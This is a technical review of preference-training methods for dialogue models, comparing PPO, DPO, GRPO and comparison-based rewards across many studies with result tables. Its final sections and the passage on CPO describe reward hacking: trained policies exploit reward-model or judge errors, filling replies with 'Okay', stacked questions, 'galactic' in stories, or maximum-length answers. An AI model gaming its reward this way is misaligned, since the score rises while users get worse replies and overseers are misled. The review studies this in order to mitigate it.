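The researchers first needed a reward model for impressions that people form over a whole conversation, such as empathy or trust. They used 1,600 conversations, each 32 turns long, between people and an older Japanese dialogue system. People had rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on twelve statements, such as "The system's utterances were consistent and coherent". The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict these ratings. On held-out conversations, its rank correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across impressions, where 1 is perfect agreement. A 1.8-billion-parameter model reached 0.32 to 0.55, and GPT-3.5, prompted without further training, reached 0.18 to 0.41.

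The dialogue training used a different dataset of 20,000 four-turn conversations about emotional situations. In the PPO runs, the reward model scored replies as the policy wrote them. For DPO, the chat model wrote two replies to each context before training began, and the one the reward model scored higher became the preferred reply. Both methods used the same reward model, which had been trained on ratings rather than comparisons. The experiment compares PPO on fresh replies with DPO on a fixed set, and cannot show whether comparisons are better feedback than scores.

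The table below compares the trained models with the same chat models before tuning. The averages and counts are calculated from the paper's results for individual runs.

| | calm, PPO | calm, DPO | youri, PPO | youri, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in target score (0 to 10) | +0.01 | +0.58 | -0.04 | +0.41 |
| Runs with lower perplexity | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Runs with higher human naturalness rating | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
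| Average change in naturalness (1 to 5) | +0.11 | +0.27 | -0.28 | -0.03 |

DPO raised the target score in all 24 of its runs, by about 0.5 on average. PPO barely changed it, with a largest gain of 0.18. These scores come from the reward model used in training, so they show that DPO learned to produce responses that model scores highly. They don't show whether the conversations improved, which Yoshida and colleagues assessed with perplexity and a human rater.

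The perplexity of replies was computed under the original chat model, with the conversation so far as context. PPO usually produced replies that were less likely under that model than its own, and so had higher perplexity. The largest increase, from 22.3 to 913.5, came when the youri model was trained to make the conversation easy to continue. DPO usually lowered perplexity, which can happen when training concentrates probability on replies that were already likely under the original model. This may make replies more natural or just more predictable.

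Perplexity seems to have been a poor guide to how natural people found the replies. Training youri with DPO to show more personality lowered its perplexity from 22.0 to 12.5 but raised its naturalness rating only from 2.08 to 2.09. The PPO run with a perplexity of 913.5 was rated 1.77, below the untuned model's 1.97 but above the 1.68 for the matching DPO run, whose perplexity was 22.9. A few garbled replies may account for most of the PPO run's high average perplexity. Oddly, the perplexity of the untuned calm model varies between 38.6 and 42.1 across the twelve impressions, although the model is the same each time.

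Yoshida and colleagues conclude that both methods made replies more natural. Their figures mostly support this for calm but not for youri, where PPO lowered naturalness in ten of twelve runs and DPO raised it in only six, two of them by 0.01. DPO scored higher than PPO on naturalness in 17 of the 24 direct comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. Even so, the best rating of any run was 3.14, on a scale where 3 means "somewhat undesirable" and 4 means natural.

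The rater also ranked the untuned, PPO and DPO replies by how strongly they gave the intended impression, ignoring fluency. DPO had the best average rank in 15 of 24 cases, PPO in six and the untuned model in two, and PPO and DPO tied in the other. For consistency, the impression closest to coherence, calm's average ranks were 1.69 with DPO, 1.85 with PPO and 1.91 untuned, where 1 is best. Youri's were 1.48 untuned, 1.50 with DPO and 1.66 with PPO, so the rater saw no improvement from DPO even though it had raised youri's consistency score from 4.01 to 4.46.

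### Dull replies and weak optimisation

The reward model gave high scores to reasonably natural replies such as "Yes" and "I think it's good", even when they conveyed little of the intended impression. Yoshida and colleagues think this is because the human ratings behind the reward model partly reflected naturalness. They suggest that this scoring probably led PPO to produce dull replies.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't fit it well. If PPO had learned to exploit a weakness in the reward model, its scores should have gone up, but they hardly changed. The same reward model also selected the preferred replies for DPO, so its bias toward dull replies could have affected both methods. The paper does not measure how often each method produced dull replies.

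A simpler explanation for PPO's poor results is that it had not learned much. PPO made two passes through the training data, while DPO made 120. Each pass takes more compute with PPO because it has to generate replies during training, so equal numbers of passes would not have been a fair comparison either. But the PPO run failed to raise its own training score, so it is weak evidence about how maximising a score affects dialogue. The paper describes no search over PPO's settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty.

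The human evaluation was also small, with one rater judging 100 items for each impression. If single ratings vary by about one point, an average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.1, so chance could explain many of the differences in naturalness. The reward model was trained on 32-turn conversations with an older system but used to score single replies by newer models in much shorter conversations, so its high correlation with human ratings may not hold for these replies.

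### Earlier comparisons that favoured PPO

Two studies from 2024 found that PPO outperformed DPO. Xu and colleagues, who also proved the theorem about policies that only DPO can reach, trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies. They evaluated the models with a reward model not used in training. The supervised starting model scored 0.532, standard DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. An iterative form of DPO, which trained on the model's own replies with labels from a reward model, scored 0.678.

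With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's replies won 42% of comparisons against standard DPO and lost 30%. Against iterative DPO, which also used newly generated replies and a reward model, they won 36% and lost 28%, so PPO's lead shrank from 12 percentage points to 8.

The researchers attribute PPO's success to three additions: normalising the advantages within each batch, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model during training. In their tests, these additions mattered far less for dialogue than for programming. On HH-RLHF, plain PPO scored 0.706, well above both forms of DPO, and the additions raised the score by only 0.012. On introductory programming problems, plain PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, and the additions raised it to 44.4%.

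Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, and this experiment supports the coverage argument more directly. Starting from a model trained on unrelated instruction data, DPO gave safe replies 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. First fine-tuning the starting model on safe replies from the preference dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both replies were unsafe brought it to 80.8%.

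After four rounds of iterative DPO, 99.9% of the model's replies were safe, slightly more than with PPO, but they were less helpful than PPO's. On a helpfulness scale where an existing safety-trained model scores zero, iterative DPO scored -2.96 and PPO scored 1.69. The DPO run with 80.8% safe replies scored 2.46, higher than PPO, so the choice of training pairs strongly affected the balance between safety and helpfulness.

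*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a smaller gap across a wider range of tests. The researchers trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets. On each dataset, both methods used the same comparisons and prompts but, as in the HH-RLHF experiment, differed in both the algorithm and the source of the replies.

PPO had the higher overall average on all five datasets, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points. Most of the lead came from coding, safety and reasoning, and PPO scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On following instructions, which is closer to ordinary chat, PPO led by 0.1 points and was ahead on three of the five datasets. Its lead was larger on AlpacaEval 2, where its win rate was 3.4 points higher on average. With HH-RLHF as the training data, the overall gap was only 0.1 points.

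The choice of dataset had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. In a separate comparison of 14 datasets, all used with DPO, scores for following instructions ranged from 43.4 to 52.8. The best results came from UltraFeedback, whose preference pairs were derived from a language model's separate ratings of several aspects of each reply.

### Five other qualities of a reply

A win rate can hide differences in what each method changes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), presented at a student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL, compares methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. It covers PPO and DPO, as well as KTO, which learns from replies marked individually as desirable or undesirable, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.

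All four methods started from the same LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and used the same mixture of general and safety-related preference data. Only PPO trained on new replies generated during training. For most qualities, an LLM judge compared each reply with a reference answer, and a method's score was the share of its replies judged at least as good as the reference.

On unfamiliar harmful prompts, DPO scored 90.5% for safety and PPO 85.7%, while KTO scored 78.5% and ORPO 73.1%. DPO also scored higher than PPO on proactivity (56% to 43%), which means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. Janiak and colleagues link this lead to DPO's long replies, which leave room for such suggestions but are excessive when the request is harmless.

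The claim that PPO is more concise is less well supported. In the main results on unfamiliar general prompts, PPO scores 58% for conciseness and DPO 32%, while for factuality PPO scores 59% and DPO 63%. But PPO's error rates in an appendix table imply scores of 17% for conciseness and 66% for factuality, which would reverse both comparisons. The judge was also least reliable on conciseness, agreeing with human annotators 63.2% of the time when there were only two possible labels.

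The five qualities do not include fluency or coherence. The judge also assessed linguistic correctness, which is close to fluency, but the paper reports only how this changed between familiar and unfamiliar prompts for a second model, Qwen2, which was not trained with PPO. Diversity gives indirect evidence about repetitive dialogue. Every method except ORPO reduced diversity compared with the supervised model by one measure, the similarity in meaning between several replies to the same prompt.

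### The same prompts and reward model for every method

Lanchantin and colleagues came much closer to isolating the effect of the algorithm. They used one reward model throughout, started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Offline DPO used replies written by the starting model rather than an unrelated one, so the gap between offline and online DPO shows the effect of replies going out of date during training.

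The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each judged both.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
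| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Going from offline to online DPO added 12 to 30 points. Online DPO and GRPO differed by at most 8 points, and which scored higher depended on the judge and the benchmark. Online DPO led in three comparisons, while GRPO led by 3.9 points when GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. Updating the model that wrote the replies only every five or ten steps still gave most of the benefit of online training.

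GRPO used more of the reward model's output than DPO did, but it had no consistent advantage on chat. On maths problems, training DPO on every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer made no substantial difference compared with using one pair.

Online DPO still requires care. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and for chat they found updates every 100 steps too unstable to use. The reward model also tended to give longer replies higher scores, and replies generally grew longer in the online and partly online runs. To limit the effect on their results, the researchers chose the final version of each model using a length-adjusted reward. They used only opening messages and LLM judges, and did not score fluency or coherence separately.

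Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, also trained chat models with on-policy DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and about 7,500 WildChat prompts. They mainly tested whether models chat better if they write out their reasoning before replying, and found that this helped with all three algorithms. GRPO gave the best overall results. Lanchantin and colleagues mostly found online DPO slightly ahead, so neither study gives a firm reason to prefer one algorithm over another for chat when both learn from fresh replies.

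Other tasks can give a clearer winner. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that GRPO consistently beat DPO, with the same prompts and starting model, on instructions whose constraints a program can check. In simulated therapy conversations, *TherapyGym* (2026) also found GRPO ahead of offline DPO with the same reward. Model size may matter as well. On maths, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that a GRPO-type method slightly trailed the best offline methods with a model of 0.5 billion parameters but led with one of 1.5 billion. This is the opposite of the prediction that smaller policies should favour reward maximisation, but that prediction assumes both methods train on fresh replies, and here only the GRPO-type method did.

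### Fresh replies or a separate reward model

Iterative DPO usually adds both new replies and a reward model to label them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate the effects of these two additions on dialogue. They trained a reward model to serve as the true preference, used it to relabel HH-RLHF, and compared offline and iterative DPO on models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both methods started with the same pairs. For iterative DPO, they also fitted a separate reward model to those pairs and used it to label new replies over three rounds.

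Iterative DPO won more often against the supervised model at both sizes. The separate reward model's predicted preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than those implied by the DPO policy, and it picked the better of two generated replies more accurately. Both models started from the same point and saw the same comparisons, so extra information cannot explain the difference. This agrees with the explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning to judge replies well is easier than learning to write good ones.

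Zhang and colleagues also built an offline method, DP3O, that uses a reward model without generating new replies. The reward model estimates the probability that one reply in each existing pair is better. The policy learns from this estimate combined with the original yes-or-no label, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. Across chat benchmarks and other tasks, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%.

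That is good evidence that part of iterative DPO's benefit comes from the reward model. But DP3O can use a separate language model to learn the preferences, and that model might contribute abilities the policy lacks. The labels in the controlled experiment also followed the Bradley-Terry model by design, which makes them easier to learn than ordinary human judgements.

### Why the results conflict

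Too little training or unsuitable settings are more likely causes of PPO's poor results in the Japanese experiment than a flawed reward model, which cannot explain them by itself. A flawed reward model would normally lead to high scores and poor replies, but PPO failed to raise the scores at all, while DPO raised them using the same reward model. PPO does not need exceptional tuning to work on dialogue, since the plain version tested by Xu and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter model on an independent measure. Repeating the Japanese PPO runs with longer training and several strengths of KL penalty would help test whether training length or settings were to blame.

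DPO did better in that experiment than in the earlier ones partly because of where the replies came from. Yoshida and colleagues built their pairs from the chat model's own replies, whereas Xu and colleagues trained standard DPO on replies from an existing dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fresh replies matter. Their offline pairs had labels from the same reward model that they used online, so having a separate reward model cannot explain the gap they found between offline and online training.

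Better reward models have had a less consistent effect on chat. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The gain from choosing the best of 16 replies was 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger. Using the larger one for PPO training, though, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 26.1% to 26.7%. Fitting it to a broader mixture of comparisons raised the win rate to 31.6% but lowered the average across all tests from 62.8 to 61.8.

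## Experiments that mix comparisons and scores

PPO and GRPO need a number for each reply, but a judge can produce that number by comparing several replies. Developers can also build the pairs that DPO needs from separate scores, as Yoshida and colleagues did with their predicted impression ratings. Researchers can therefore change the form of the feedback while keeping the training algorithm the same.

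### Four replies with almost the same score

Suppose a model playing a character from a novel writes four replies, P, Q, R and S, to the same message. A judge that reads each reply alone gives them 8, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. When the same judge sees the replies two at a time, it clearly prefers P to the other three, Q to R and S, and R to S. The table shows the advantages GRPO would calculate from the scores and from the number of comparisons each reply won.

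| Reply | Score | Advantage from scores | Comparisons won | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Q | 8 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| R | 8 | 0.58 | 1 | -0.45 |
| S | 7 | -1.73 | 0 | -1.34 |

Training on the scores encourages R exactly as much as P, whereas training on the win counts discourages R. The scores also make GRPO very sensitive to small errors. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, S would get the same advantage of -1.73 whether it scored 7.9 or 2. If the judge mistakenly gave P, the best reply, 7.9 and the others 8, P would get -1.73. If all four scored 8, GRPO would learn nothing about which reply was better.

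DPO loses less information here. If it trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies, it pairs S with one of the three replies that scored 8. Each of the three possible pairs ranks its replies correctly, although R over S is less informative than P over S.

### Scoring the whole group together

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed Comparative Policy Optimization (*CPO*) for role-playing dialogue, where this problem is common. Two replies may differ only in tone or in how well they fit the character, and a vague scoring rule can give both the same score. A judge may also score the same reply differently each time, giving it 0.8 once and 0.7 or 0.9 another time.

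CPO changes only the scoring step of GRPO. The policy generates 16 replies to the same conversation, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, receives them all in one prompt. It analyses each reply, ranks it within the group and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The reward is this score minus a length penalty. The penalty is zero up to 68 tokens, then grows to about 0.47 at 128 tokens. Any longer reply gets a reward of zero.

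Ye and colleagues tested the judging method separately by having people and three LLM judges score five replies to each of 50 conversations. Showing the judges all five replies together raised their correlation with the human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for the Qwen model used in training. This is direct evidence, though from a small sample, that comparing replies improves the feedback.

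The effect on the trained models was smaller. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark that uses a reward model to score replies from 1 to 5, CPO averaged higher than GRPO by 0.06 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.01 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.04 for Llama 3 8B. For the two larger models, CPO only equalled the supervised starting model, while GRPO fell slightly below it. On a second benchmark, CharacterBench, CPO scored 0.04 to 0.08 higher than GRPO.

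In a comparison of whole conversations, two models each held a 15-turn conversation with the same user simulator, and DeepSeek-R1 chose the better transcript. CPO beat both GRPO and the starting model at all three model sizes. Three graduate students who compared conversations from the 7B models also preferred CPO to both, but by smaller margins, and their agreement was moderate (0.473, where 0 is chance). The characters were the same ones used in training, so this test does not measure how well the gains carry over to new characters. The judge's instructions also ranked engagement above coherence, so the winning conversation was not necessarily the more coherent one.

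### Comparing random pairs

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPR-GDE, which also builds on GRPO. Its judge compares replies instead of scoring them. The policy writes eight replies to a prompt, and the algorithm randomly divides them into four pairs. The judge sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, and must choose a winner each time. If it chooses the same reply both times, that reply wins. If its choice changes with the order, the algorithm treats the pair as a tie and drops both replies from the update.

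Every loser receives the same negative reward. Each winner receives a fixed positive amount multiplied by the length of the shortest winner in the group and divided by its own length. If that amount is 1 and the winners are 40 and 80 tokens long, they receive 1 and 0.5, while each loser receives -1. If the other two pairs are ties, the four remaining replies have advantages of about 1.26, 0.70, -0.98 and -0.98, before any reward for diversity.

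The diversity term is meant to stop the policy from giving nearly the same answer every time. The algorithm divides the replies into small subgroups, represents each reply's meaning as a list of numbers, and measures how far each reply is from its subgroup's average. The most distant reply receives a diversity reward of 1 and the closest receives 0. If the replies are all too similar, the algorithm gives no diversity reward. A weight controls how much this term adds to the pairwise reward.

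Random pairing makes the signal noisier than a full ranking. In the example above, pairing P with Q and R with S would give the four replies advantages of 1, -1, 1 and -1 if they were equally long. Training would discourage the second-best reply and encourage the third-best. Either of the other two pairings would make P and Q the winners. Averaged over all three pairings, the advantages are 1, 0.33, -0.33 and -1, which is the right order, but a single update may still favour R over Q.

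Cao and colleagues compared PPR-GDE with PPO and GRPO on three small Qwen models. In both baselines, the judge scored each reply as a whole number from 0 to 5, which makes ties likely. The table compares GRPO and PPR-GDE on three qualities, which an LLM judge scored from 0 to 5, and on the average number of distinct clusters of meaning among replies to the same prompt.

| Model and method | Speaking style | Character knowledge | General answer quality | Clusters of meaning |
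|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 4.88 | 4.79 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| 3B, PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 4.81 | 4.66 | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| 1.5B, PPR-GDE | 4.94 | 4.86 | 2.82 | 3.02 |
| 0.6B, GRPO | 4.80 | 4.66 | 2.99 | 1.39 |
| 0.6B, PPR-GDE | 4.97 | 4.94 | 2.25 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE improved speaking style and character knowledge at every model size, though GRPO's scores were already close to 5, leaving little room for improvement. General answer quality, which measures whether a reply's content is reasonable regardless of style, fell sharply for the smallest model. Both methods made the models' replies less varied than before training, when the averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.08 clusters.

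In an ablation on the 3B model, replacing the pairwise reward with a scalar one while keeping the diversity term lowered the speaking style score from 4.99 to 4.22. Most of this drop seems to come from combining scalar scores with a diversity term that outweighed them, rather than from losing the pairwise comparison, because plain GRPO also used a scalar reward and scored 4.88. The number of clusters in the ablation run rose to 7.67, more than twice the untrained model's 3.28.

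Comparing GRPO with a version of PPR-GDE that lacks the diversity term gives a better estimate of the effect of pairwise rewards. Speaking style scored 4.88 with GRPO and 4.97 with pairwise rewards, character knowledge 4.79 and 4.90, and general answer quality 2.51 and 2.81. The pairwise version scored higher on all three, but it also dropped ties and rewarded shorter winners, so the gain may not come entirely from comparing replies.

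The paper reports no separate scores for fluency or coherence, and its sample replies raise doubts about both. When asked what gives people warmth and comfort, the model playing the poet Li Bai wrote a long speech that repeatedly called the listener's presence "spring". A model playing an emperor repeated two whole sentences word for word in one answer. The length rule compares winning replies only with one another, so it cannot prevent such replies if all the winning ones are long.

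### Turning scores into pairs

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, went the other way and used scores to build pairs for DPO. Their system transcribes what the user says, writes a text reply and then speaks it. A spoken reply can be sensible but hard to understand, or clear but emotionally wrong. The researchers therefore built a separate set of pairs for each of four qualities, using recorded telephone conversations as the contexts:

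- For coherence and relevance, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored ten text replies from 0 to 10. A preferred reply had to score above 6 and contain little repetition. A rejected reply scored below 5 or was too repetitive. This produced 51,100 pairs.
- For audio quality, an automatic model predicted how natural each recording would sound to listeners, and the best and worst recordings of the same text formed a pair. There were 32,000 of these.
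- For intelligibility, a speech recogniser transcribed each recording. The researchers compared the transcript with the text that the system had meant to say and built 61,000 pairs from recordings with clearly different error rates.
- For emotion, the preferred recording was the one whose emotion best matched the human speaker's in the original conversation. The rejected one matched it worst. This produced 21,600 pairs.

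AutoBLEU measures repetition and rises when a reply reuses its own phrases. A reply above the cut-off of 30 could be rejected even if the judge had given it a high score. Training on the resulting pairs cut average AutoBLEU from 68.3 to 56.5. Much of this improvement may come from the filter rather than from the judge's coherence scores.

Both recordings in an audio, intelligibility or emotion pair used the same words, so these pairs taught the model only how to speak a reply. Training on the coherence pairs changed only the probability of the text. As usual with DPO, the size of the score gap had no effect, so a pair of text replies scoring 6.5 and 4.5 counted as much as a pair scoring 9 and 1.

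The researchers trained on each set alone and then on several together. The table's "Own pairs only" column gives each quality's result after training on its own set. They left the emotion pairs out of the three-set run.

| Measure | Before | Own pairs only | Three sets | All four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and relevance (0 to 10, higher is better) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.29 | 6.33 |
| Predicted audio quality (higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
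| Word error rate (lower is better) | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Average emotion rank (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | not reported | 3.00 |

Each set improved its target quality. Arora and colleagues did not report how training on one set affected the other three qualities, so their experiment cannot show whether, for example, training for clear speech made the delivery less emotional. The joint runs give only indirect evidence. Adding the emotion pairs raised the error rate from 1.0% to 1.7%, and the model trained on all four sets ranked worse on emotion than it had before training.

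Arora and colleagues suggest that the coherence judge favoured safe, generic replies that left less room for emotion. That is plausible, but emotion pairs also made up only 13% of the combined data, so the other sets may have outweighed them. The three-set model's low error rate may have come from the audio and coherence pairs helping with intelligibility, or from training on more than twice as many pairs.

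The text became more coherent mainly because training on the coherence pairs reduced the share of replies scoring below 5, from 10.2% to 7.1%. Perplexity under GPT-2 also fell slightly, from 21.2 to 19.9. But some replies became dull. For example, when a user began to describe a problem they had when they went into teaching, the human speaker in the original recording asked what grade they taught, while the trained system answered, "Yeah, I think that's true." The study had no human evaluation, and the judge of coherence was a smaller model from the same Qwen family as the judge that chose the pairs.

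A second study used scores to create preference pairs for conversations with several speakers. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation*, trained one model to rewrite unclear messages and another to reply. They scored rewrites on coherence, measured by a classifier's confidence in the correct addressee of each message, and on how closely the resulting reply matched the human one. The rewrites with the best and worst combined scores became a pair for the rewriting model. For the replying model, they chose pairs using only the reply scores.

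Human raters judged 79% of the resulting replies coherent and 94% fluent, compared with 71% and 90% for supervised fine-tuning. Part of that gain may come from rewriting the conversation rather than from DPO. Picking the best and worst candidates by GPT-4's coherence scores instead of the classifier's made almost no difference to how closely replies matched the human ones.

### Cost and bias

Comparing every pair among $n$ replies in both orders takes $n(n-1)$ judge calls, or 56 for eight replies and 240 for sixteen. Scoring each reply separately takes only $n$ calls.

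Both role-play methods avoid most of this extra computation. CPO uses one long prompt for all 16 replies. PPR-GDE makes eight calls for eight replies, the same number as separate scoring, but each call includes two replies, and each reply is compared with only one opponent. Judge calls that end in ties also contribute nothing to its training.

Comparing replies does not remove a judge's biases. Judging each pair in both orders corrects for position bias, but a judge that prefers long replies will choose the longer one both times. In CPO, the judge's prompt included an instruction to penalise overlong answers severely, but without the separate length penalty, replies still reached the maximum length within a few training steps, an example of reward hacking against an LLM judge.

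### Whether comparison or DPO makes the difference

Ye and colleagues also used both kinds of scoring to choose pairs for DPO. For each conversation, they sampled 16 replies and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table shows how the form of feedback and the training method affected CharacterEval scores.

| Training and scoring | Qwen fluency | Qwen coherence | Qwen overall | Llama fluency | Llama coherence | Llama overall |
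|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 3.51 | 3.92 | 3.29 | 3.38 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| GRPO, replies scored separately | 3.54 | 3.96 | 3.30 | 3.35 | 3.79 | 3.16 |
| CPO, replies scored together | 3.58 | 3.97 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 3.81 | 3.20 |
| DPO, replies scored separately | 3.26 | 3.62 | 3.29 | 3.53 | 3.91 | 3.44 |
| DPO, replies scored together | 3.57 | 3.96 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 3.91 | 3.49 |

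Scoring replies together raised the overall result for both Llama and Qwen under both GRPO and DPO, so comparing replies can help even without DPO. It changed fluency and coherence by at most 0.04 under GRPO and not at all for Llama under DPO. For Qwen, however, DPO with separate scores made replies less fluent and coherent than the starting model's, and scoring replies together prevented this decline. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on the best reply alone, scoring replies together made Qwen slightly better but Llama slightly worse.

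The table is not a fair test of DPO against reinforcement learning, although DPO appears to do better, especially for Llama. DPO's replies grew to an average of 128 tokens, the maximum allowed, and Ye and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its scores. DPO also trained on replies sampled in advance, while GRPO and CPO trained on replies sampled during training. GRPO hardly changed the starting model's scores, so it may have needed more training or different settings.

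Of the other studies, Cao, Peng and colleagues did not test DPO, and the two that turned scores into pairs used only DPO. The trials therefore support a modest benefit from comparison in role-playing dialogue, but they do not show that DPO uses the same judgements better than GRPO. To test that, researchers would need to give both algorithms fresh replies with the same group scores and keep reply lengths similar.

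## How maximising a score degrades dialogue

A reward model learns from a limited set of pairwise comparisons, so it scores some replies higher than people would. A policy trained to raise that score produces more of the replies the model overrates. The same happens when the score comes from an LLM judge or a formula, because the policy is still trained to raise it.

### From a small error to a habit

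Suppose the better replies in an airline's comparison data often began with "Okay". A reward model fitted to that data might add 0.2 points for the word, although the word doesn't help the passenger. When the policy occasionally opens a reply with "Okay", that reply scores slightly higher than the rest of its group. Training then makes such replies more common in the next batch, and the average score rises.

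Under the KL-penalised objective, a small error in the reward model can greatly change how often a feature appears. If the error adds $\delta$ points to replies with the feature, the best policy multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, other things being equal. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and $\delta$ at 0.2, the factor is about 55. If the reference model opens 1% of its replies with "Okay", the best policy does so in about 36%. An error of 0.3 points would raise the share to about 80%. In a single comparison, a lead of 0.2 points gives a reply only a 55% chance of winning, so tests of the reward model on held-out pairs could easily miss the error.

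Quality often improves before it declines. Early in training, the sampled replies differ widely in quality, and the score mostly tracks those differences. Once most replies are reasonably good, more of the variation in score comes from the reward model's errors. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed this change in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They converted the reward model's scores into the probability that a new reply beats one from the reference model, and compared this with the win rate given by a separate LLM judge. The two agreed at first, but agreed less closely once the predicted probability passed about 0.8.

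Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, used its labels to fit smaller reward models, and then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the large model's score by

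$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks when $\log d$ equals $a/b - 1$, so a reward model with a smaller $b$ relative to $a$ allows more training before quality falls.

Researchers now commonly diagnose reward hacking when the training score rises but an independent measure falls. The dull replies that Yoshida and colleagues got from PPO do not fit this pattern.

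### Two hundred steps of counselling

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how dialogue gets worse when a policy is trained to maximise a score. The researchers, several of whom work at the healthcare company Sword Health, trained a policy to act as a counsellor. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which they had already fine-tuned for clinical use, and trained it for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the policy generated 16 replies to each of 32 conversations. Every reply was scored by a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to preferences taken from clinical psychologists' annotations.

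To check quality independently, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The trained policy talked with 50 simulated patients for ten turns each. Its average rating peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept increasing. The table shows where the rating declined. The "end" columns average the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200, and the last column is for a second run that added penalties to the reward.

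| Criterion | Reward model only, best checkpoint | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
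| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

The last of the five criteria covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Its score fell by 0.77 points, about three times as much as any other, so much of the damage was to the manner of the replies. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A reader who saw only one reply might not have noticed the problem, because "Okay" is a harmless opening until a patient hears it in most turns. Other habits included asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, and ending with a choice between two options.

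Some replies also showed a misunderstanding of the conversation. One patient, asked what had made them smile that day, mentioned meeting their wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream together. The policy generated a fluent, warm question about what she had been like "on that first date", although the patient had described an ordinary afternoon in their marriage.

The same training method narrowed creative writing even further. When the reward model was fitted to human preferences between stories, almost every generated story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

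Baldo and colleagues then tried two changes that might have prevented the problem. In the first, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of their scores. The reward model's input now included earlier replies, so it could in principle give a lower score to a third "Okay" in a row. MindEval ratings still rose and then fell as the reward climbed, and the policy developed some of the same habits, including stacked questions.

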